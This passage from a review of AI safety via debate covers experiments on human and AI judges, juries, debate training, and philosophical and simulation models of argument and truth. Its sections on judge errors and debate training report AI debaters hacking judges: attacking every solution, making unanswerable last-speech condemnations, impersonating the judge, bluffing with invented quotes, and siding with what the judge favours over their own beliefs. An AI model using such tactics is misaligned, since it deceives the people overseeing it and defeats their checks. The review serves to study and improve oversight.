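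Rahman and colleagues found that judges were 4% to 10% more accurate after debate than after consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views rose by up to 15.2%, while sceptical judges who had started out wrong improved less, by 4.7%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned them, and the false one is that it paid for early research and then decided the idea would not work. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about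 their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and half with a false one.

Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The debate group's initial accuracy was low, given that guessing would give 50%. This may be because Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to be tempting. But if the group was partly unlucky, some of the rise would have happened on a second guess even without a debate. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also modest, since a judge at that level still picks the wrong side in more than two debates out of five.

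Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of the time for all judges who read a debate on their question. A supervisor could use confidence ratings to set aside doubtful verdicts, but only 28% of the judgments reached that threshold.

AI judges reading the same debates gave mixed results. They already knew many of the answers, so most of them started far above 50%.

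| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. After consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6%, which was also a significant drop. When a judge already knows the answer, a persuasive argument for the wrong one can reduce accuracy by more than the reply restores.

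Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when its assigned belief was true, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges to answer from their assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept answering wrongly may only have been following the first instruction.

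In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had them debate with a weaker model as judge. The debaters won more often when they defended the views they had stated. This fits the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, but the questions had no agreed answers, so the result shows an advantage for sincere debaters, not necessarily for correct ones.

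But they also found that when another model compared arguments by the same debater side by side, it rated arguments for the side the debater did not believe as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. And when the debaters could choose a side after reading a description of the judge, they tended to choose the one the judge seemed likely to favour over the one they believed.

### Errors that a debater can exploit

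A judge's random errors hurt both debaters equally, but predictable errors help whichever debater can trigger them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such systematic errors can let the dishonest debater win.

If a liar steers the debate to a kind of question the judge gets wrong, even a perfect opponent may not help. Suppose the judge nearly always misjudges percentages of percentages, and the flaw in the liar's case is in such a calculation. Even when the opponent points out the flaw, the judge will probably decide that the calculation is correct.

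Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric can move human judges. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI debaters accuse either the culprit or an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tactics:

- repeating an early piece of information so that it dominates the case
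- adding length
- adding technical or legal jargon
- using a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues applied each tactic equally often for and against the real culprit. If 60% of judges would otherwise name the culprit, a shift of that size would raise that to about 69% when the honest side used the tactic and lower it to about 51% when the liar did.

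The four tactics had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but each was tested on too few judges to show that it worked by itself. Liu and colleagues had also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The experiment therefore measured the effect of selected rhetoric, and an average debater's rhetoric might have less effect. But training selects for whatever wins, so we should expect trained debaters to use selected rhetoric.

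Human judges' own knowledge can also make a method of supervision look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments on simple methods for supervising AI systems and reported in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of seven 87%. On questions where a shared bias means that each judge is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 22% for three judges and 13% for seven. Adding judges therefore helps a dishonest debater who can steer the dispute to such a question.

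*SLMJury* (2026) found that juries of three models were about as accurate as the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. The task was to decide whether answers were correct. The best single judge, a small Microsoft model called Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten juries of three that could be formed from the top five judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time and the worst 88.82%.

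Voting worked better among people. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into majority votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in any of their human experiments. Discussing the question in small groups after the debate did not help, as participants were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

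For AI judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. Carro and colleagues gave some members of each panel a false general belief and the others a true one. In panels consisting only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither voting nor weighted voting produced a significant gain, and increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

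Discussion made these judges more likely to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority on a panel of seven changed their answer during discussion.

| Panel of seven | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels that mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. The debaters were also not trying to exploit the panel. A debater trained against a mixed panel might find an error that all the judges share.

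### What debaters learn when they train to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary language models following instructions, whereas the original proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts. Training could improve the quality of the debaters' answers, the accuracy of the verdicts, or both, but one sometimes improves without the other.

Wells and colleagues saw them move in opposite directions in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). They trained one model to play both proposer and critic in debates about competition mathematics. The proposer earned points when a weaker judge accepted its solution, and the critic earned points when the judge rejected it. The judge never saw the right answers, which Wells and colleagues used only to measure the results.

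With the weaker judge, the proposer's solutions became more accurate than those of a model trained without a critic, though less accurate than those of a model trained directly on the right answers. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, calling correct work incomplete or inadequate. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution in its first speech and condemned it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

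The weak judge increasingly gave in to the critic and rejected correct solutions. A win for the critic therefore became poor evidence that the solution was wrong, even though the solutions were better than ever. The proposer still had a reason to improve, perhaps because the hostile judge was slightly more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. This may be acceptable to someone who wants only a better problem-solver, but not to someone who wants to rely on the verdict.

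Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic spoke last and gained only from rejection, whether or not its criticism was honest. A stronger judge drifted the same way, but took longer to do so. They describe the results as preliminary, and each training curve they show comes from a single run.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) got a better result with larger Google models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge gives the score, and reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting errors in that scoring instead of doing the task well. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

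Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and wrote comments in which it pretended to be the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included this kind of impersonation. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its scores for the model kept rising while the solutions became less accurate.

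With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to match the right answers for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the right answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

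The result depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge.

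They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotes and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply kept the judge accurate for longer. Elasky and colleagues had found replies nearly useless, but their critics had not been trained to win and were free to agree, so there was probably less bluffing to expose.

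Rewards affected behaviour more than instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics still learned to attack nearly every solution because they earned points only when the solver lost. Rewards could also encourage honesty. Solvers told to give wrong answers started badly but soon ignored the instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, evidently because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

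It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many attempts and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Longer debates were harder to exploit, but selecting for better critics as well as better solutions gave no measurable advantage over a fixed critic. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The two groups used different methods and tasks, and neither has explained the disagreement.

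To see what was holding the critic back, Kenton and colleagues also used the right answers to train it to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, which it learned to do well. They then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, and they suggest this may be because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

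## Whether repeated argument brings a group closer to the truth

In those experiments, each verdict counted as right or wrong on its own. Outside the laboratory, people often argue about the same question for years, and a case that wins today may lose later when somebody finds its flaw. So a kind of dialogue in which the wrong side often wins might still lead people to the truth eventually.

### Botting's long-run argument

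Botting (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, defends pragma-dialectics while accepting that two gamblers can follow every rule of discussion and still agree, wrongly, that tails is due after five heads. He points out that people keep their commitments from earlier discussions until they say something incompatible. If the gamblers also believe what they see, they will become committed to a growing list of failed predictions, which will eventually contradict their rule about tails.

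Botting compares agreement to eyesight, which is a generally reliable source of beliefs even though people sometimes see things wrongly and can't always tell when. He concludes that any agreement reached under the rules is probably true unless there is evidence against it. His claim is much bolder than that of Garssen and van Laar, who deny that critical discussion aims at truth at all.

Part of the argument comes from a 1940s dispute between the philosophers Felix Kaufmann and Ernest Nagel. Kaufmann held that a scientific decision is correct or incorrect only relative to the rules scientists accept at the time. Nagel objected that magic would then be just as correct as science, since it has its own rules. Kaufmann answered that people can compare the two by their successful predictions if both include a rule about testing predictions. Nagel then imagined consulting two physicians who agree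 on the facts but follow different rules and reach different conclusions. He would find it "small comfort" that each had followed their own rules, and would want to know whose rules solved more problems. Botting finds this reply odd because Kaufmann had already said that the more successful rules are better.

### From consistency to truth

This kind of criticism works by exposing contradictions. Botting acknowledges that a set of claims can be consistent without being true, and removing a contradiction can even make someone's beliefs less accurate.

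Suppose a courier believes that the wind is above 80 kilometres an hour, that the bridge is open, and that his parcel will arrive on time. He is wrong about the wind, which is light, but right about the other two. A colleague points out that the bridge closes in winds above 80. He has to give up one of his beliefs, and he decides that the bridge must be closed. She then points out that if the bridge is closed, the parcel will be late, so he concludes that it will be late. Everything she told him was correct, and his beliefs are now consistent, but all three are false.

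Looking at a wind gauge would have corrected his mistake. Botting's argument therefore depends on observation as well as criticism. He says himself that the rules correct bad reasoning provided that the participants accept the evidence of their senses.

### Lumer's objection and Botting's answer

Lumer replies that in that case the rules of discussion don't explain why people reach the truth. The rules neither require nor forbid testing beliefs against experience. If people agree on something true, he argues, it is because they used good standards of evidence they already had.

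He also doubts that failed predictions would force everyone to change their minds. When religious practices failed to prevent a disaster, for example, believers could interpret the disaster as a divine trial or punishment, which let them accept what they had seen without contradicting their beliefs.

Even the gamblers are harder to refute than Botting suggests, because most would say only that tails is more likely, and one more head doesn't contradict that. Lumer says that a refutation could require thousands of trials. Suppose a gambler thinks that tails has a 60% chance after five heads in a row. Telling this from 50%, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take about 265 tosses that each come straight after five heads. Only one toss in 32 does, so someone would need about 8,500 tosses in all. If the gambler said 51%, it would take more than 850,000.

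Scientists can collect that much evidence because they keep written records and build on each other's work. Lumer points out that most discussions are short, involve few people and leave no record. He thinks the chance that an everyday agreement is true may or may not be slightly above 50%, depending on how often people use good standards.

In *Pragma-Dialectics Epistemologized*, Botting (2012) replies that his critics confuse a bad result with a bad set of rules. He argues that to show the rules do not lead to the truth, they would have to show that people who apply them repeatedly fail to get closer to it. He also considers the objection that he commits the gambler's fallacy by expecting errors to correct themselves, and answers that coin tosses are independent, whereas people can learn from earlier discussions.

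Botting is right that one false agreement cannot refute a claim about the long run. But he doesn't show how quickly errors disappear, or that they disappear faster than new ones arise. He grants that people can protect a belief forever by adjusting it, and says only that doing so would eventually stop being rational. The participants could disagree about when that happens, and the rules would not settle the disagreement.

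Botting's argument works best for beliefs that lead to clear predictions, which people then check and remember. It hardly applies to the two voters who think the most handsome candidate should win, since no election result could contradict them. Botting also leaves open whether rules with built-in standards of evidence would work better. Lumer thinks they obviously would, and compares relying on pragma-dialectics for truth to heating a room with candles.

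### Simulated debates

Researchers can use computer simulations to study the long run, because the programmer decides what is true and can count how many true beliefs the debaters end up with. In *Debate Dynamics: How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs*, Betz (2013) uses simulations to study whether controversy leads to agreement and whether it leads to truth. The subtitle suggests a hopeful answer.

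*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds on his framework, in which a position is a complete list of which propositions someone accepts and which they reject. The courier's three propositions allow 2³ = 8 positions. An argument rules out every position that accepts its premises and rejects its conclusion, so "the wind is above 80, therefore the bridge is closed" rules out two of the eight. Debaters whose position has been ruled out move to a remaining one, changing their minds about as few propositions as possible.

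The starting positions matter too. Two random positions on 20 propositions differ on between 5 and 15 of them about 99% of the time, so random draws would almost never produce debaters who nearly agree or who disagree about nearly everything. The chapter *An Introduction to the Theory of Dialectical Structures* (Betz, 2013) uses a procedure for choosing positions that makes both cases more common.

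In the basic version of Handfield and colleagues' model, no argument rules out the true position. If the debaters keep finding new arguments until only one position is left, they will agree on the true one. Agreement before then is weaker evidence that they are right. After the colleague's two arguments, four of the eight positions remain, and she and the courier could agree on any of them, including the one that is wrong about everything.

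Betz compares four ways of choosing arguments:

| Strategy | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | The arguer accepts them | The arguer accepts it |
| Attack | The arguer accepts them | The opponent rejects it |
| Convert | The opponent accepts them | The arguer accepts it |
| Undercut | The opponent accepts them | The opponent rejects it |

The courier's colleague was undercutting, because she argued from what he believed to something he denied. Such an argument always forces the opponent to change position. Handfield and colleagues call a strategy bold if it forces either the opponent or the arguer to change position in this way. They found that pairs of debaters tended to be most accurate when at least one was bold. Pairs did much worse when both used conservative strategies, such as fortifying, which never force either debater to change position.

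### The cost of changing one's mind

Handfield and colleagues assume that people dislike changing their minds, so debaters who want the truth may not use bold arguments even if those work best. Each debater's score is w × v − d, where v is the number of true beliefs they end up with, d is the number of times they changed their mind about a proposition, and w is how much they care about truth. A debater with a w of 3 would accept up to three changes of mind for one more true belief.

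Handfield and colleagues worked out the equilibria for three propositions. In one set of results, they gave the debate an 80% chance of continuing at each step. With a w of 2.5, both debaters would be better off if they engaged with each other, but in equilibrium at least one refuses to debate, so both keep their random starting beliefs, which are right half the time. With a w of 9.5, both arguing boldly is an equilibrium. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, because neither can debate alone.

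In the intermediate case, one debater argues boldly while the other uses milder arguments that are less likely to disturb their own beliefs. The milder debater free-rides on the bold one's work in eliminating positions. This makes the pair somewhat less accurate than two bold debaters.

Caring more about the truth can even make the pair less accurate. For some values of w, the debaters choose their strategies at random in every equilibrium, as people do in rock-paper-scissors. This is stable only if each debater makes the other indifferent between the available strategies. If one debater comes to care more about the truth, the other must frustrate that aim more often to keep the first indifferent. Real debaters probably don't calculate like this, and the effect appears only in a narrow range of cases.

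Long, bold debates become risky if debaters sometimes accept a bad argument that rules out the truth. If each argument had a 2% chance of eliminating the true position, that position would survive 50 arguments only 36% of the time. Handfield and colleagues found that with such errors, less argumentative strategies do better in long debates, because the debaters may reach a stalemate before they make more of them. Their model never lets an eliminated position return, but real people can reopen a question, as Botting expects them to.

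### Biased groups

People also tend to overrate arguments for their beliefs and underrate arguments against them, which psychologists call myside bias. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, simulated discussions among people with this bias.

They measure an argument by how many times likelier its claim would be if the listener's belief were false than if it were true. Suppose Olga is 80% sure that Paul's car is unsafe and hears an argument with a ratio of 4. An unbiased listener would become 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 50% sure. A biased listener with a belief b of at least 0.5 first multiplies the ratio by

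2(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the bias. If γ is 0.5, this comes to 2/3, so Olga treats the ratio as 2.67 and remains 60% sure.

With this bias, the order of the arguments matters. If Olga starts out undecided and hears two equally strong arguments, first that the car is unsafe and then that it is safe, she ends up 60% sure that it is unsafe. If she hears them in the opposite order, she ends up 40% sure.

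Baccini and colleagues ran 30,000 simulated discussions for each combination of settings and checked whether the majority was right. In each discussion, a group of 11 to 501 people considered a yes-or-no question. Their average belief in the right answer was always above 50%. At each step, a random person gave an argument for the side they favoured, and everyone else updated their beliefs. Even without bias, discussion made the majority less reliable.

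| Group size | Majority right before discussion | Majority right after unbiased discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 501 | 83.3% | 52.2% |

The main reason is that the simulations assumed people who were right were no more likely to find a strong argument than people who were wrong. A few strong arguments for the wrong answer could therefore win over the group, and the people they persuaded would then argue for that answer too. The simulations show what discussion does when being right gives nobody an advantage in arguing, but supporters of AI safety debate believe that it does give an advantage.

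The result about group size also needs careful interpretation. When a group's average belief is above 50%, people who lean the right way often have a wide lead if the group is small, but usually a narrow one if it is large. The first speaker in a large group is therefore almost as likely to be wrong as right. A vote can still detect a narrow lead, but a few speeches in a discussion may eliminate it.

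When everyone was equally biased, small groups ended with a correct majority somewhat more often than unbiased ones did, but only because fewer people changed their minds and more of the original majorities survived. Who was biased mattered more. If the people who started out right were more stubborn, they kept their view and persuaded some of those who were wrong, and the majority was then right more often than in an unbiased group of any size tested. The majority was right less often if the people who started out wrong were more stubborn. A group can't use this result to choose its members, because it would first have to know who was right.

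### How people do

In some tasks, people who are right do have better arguments. Psychologists often use a puzzle with four cards, which show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must work out which cards they have to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. Someone who sees the answer can easily prove it, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could.

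For *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a puzzle of this kind to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of five or six has about a 40% chance of including someone who could solve it alone. Some groups therefore probably worked out the answer together, although the samples were small.

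In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier studied how the right answer spreads in a group. A member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. People given good arguments for the right answer often changed their minds, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. This is the pattern that Baccini and colleagues found most favourable, in which people who are right keep their answer and people who are wrong can be persuaded.

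Larger experiments have also found benefits. Baccini and colleagues describe one with 5,180 people and another with 33 crowds of 20 to 208 people. But people talked in groups of five in the first and eight in the second, so neither experiment shows what happens when hundreds of people argue together.

Discussion is less dependable when nobody can prove the answer. In a study by Carro and colleagues, for example, human judges became no more accurate by discussing an AI debate in small groups. People may also resist a proof if they dislike its conclusion. Baccini and colleagues cite an experiment using arguments about abortion, in which participants had trouble accepting valid arguments for conclusions they opposed and rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions they agreed with.

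Arguing for a side can also change what the arguer believes. In *Self-Persuasion*, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied this at international debating competitions. The organisers assigned experienced debaters to sides at random, so the side they argued for could not reflect what they already knew. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards their assigned side and became more confident in its case. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing both sides, and offering debaters ten times as much money for accurate answers did not remove them.
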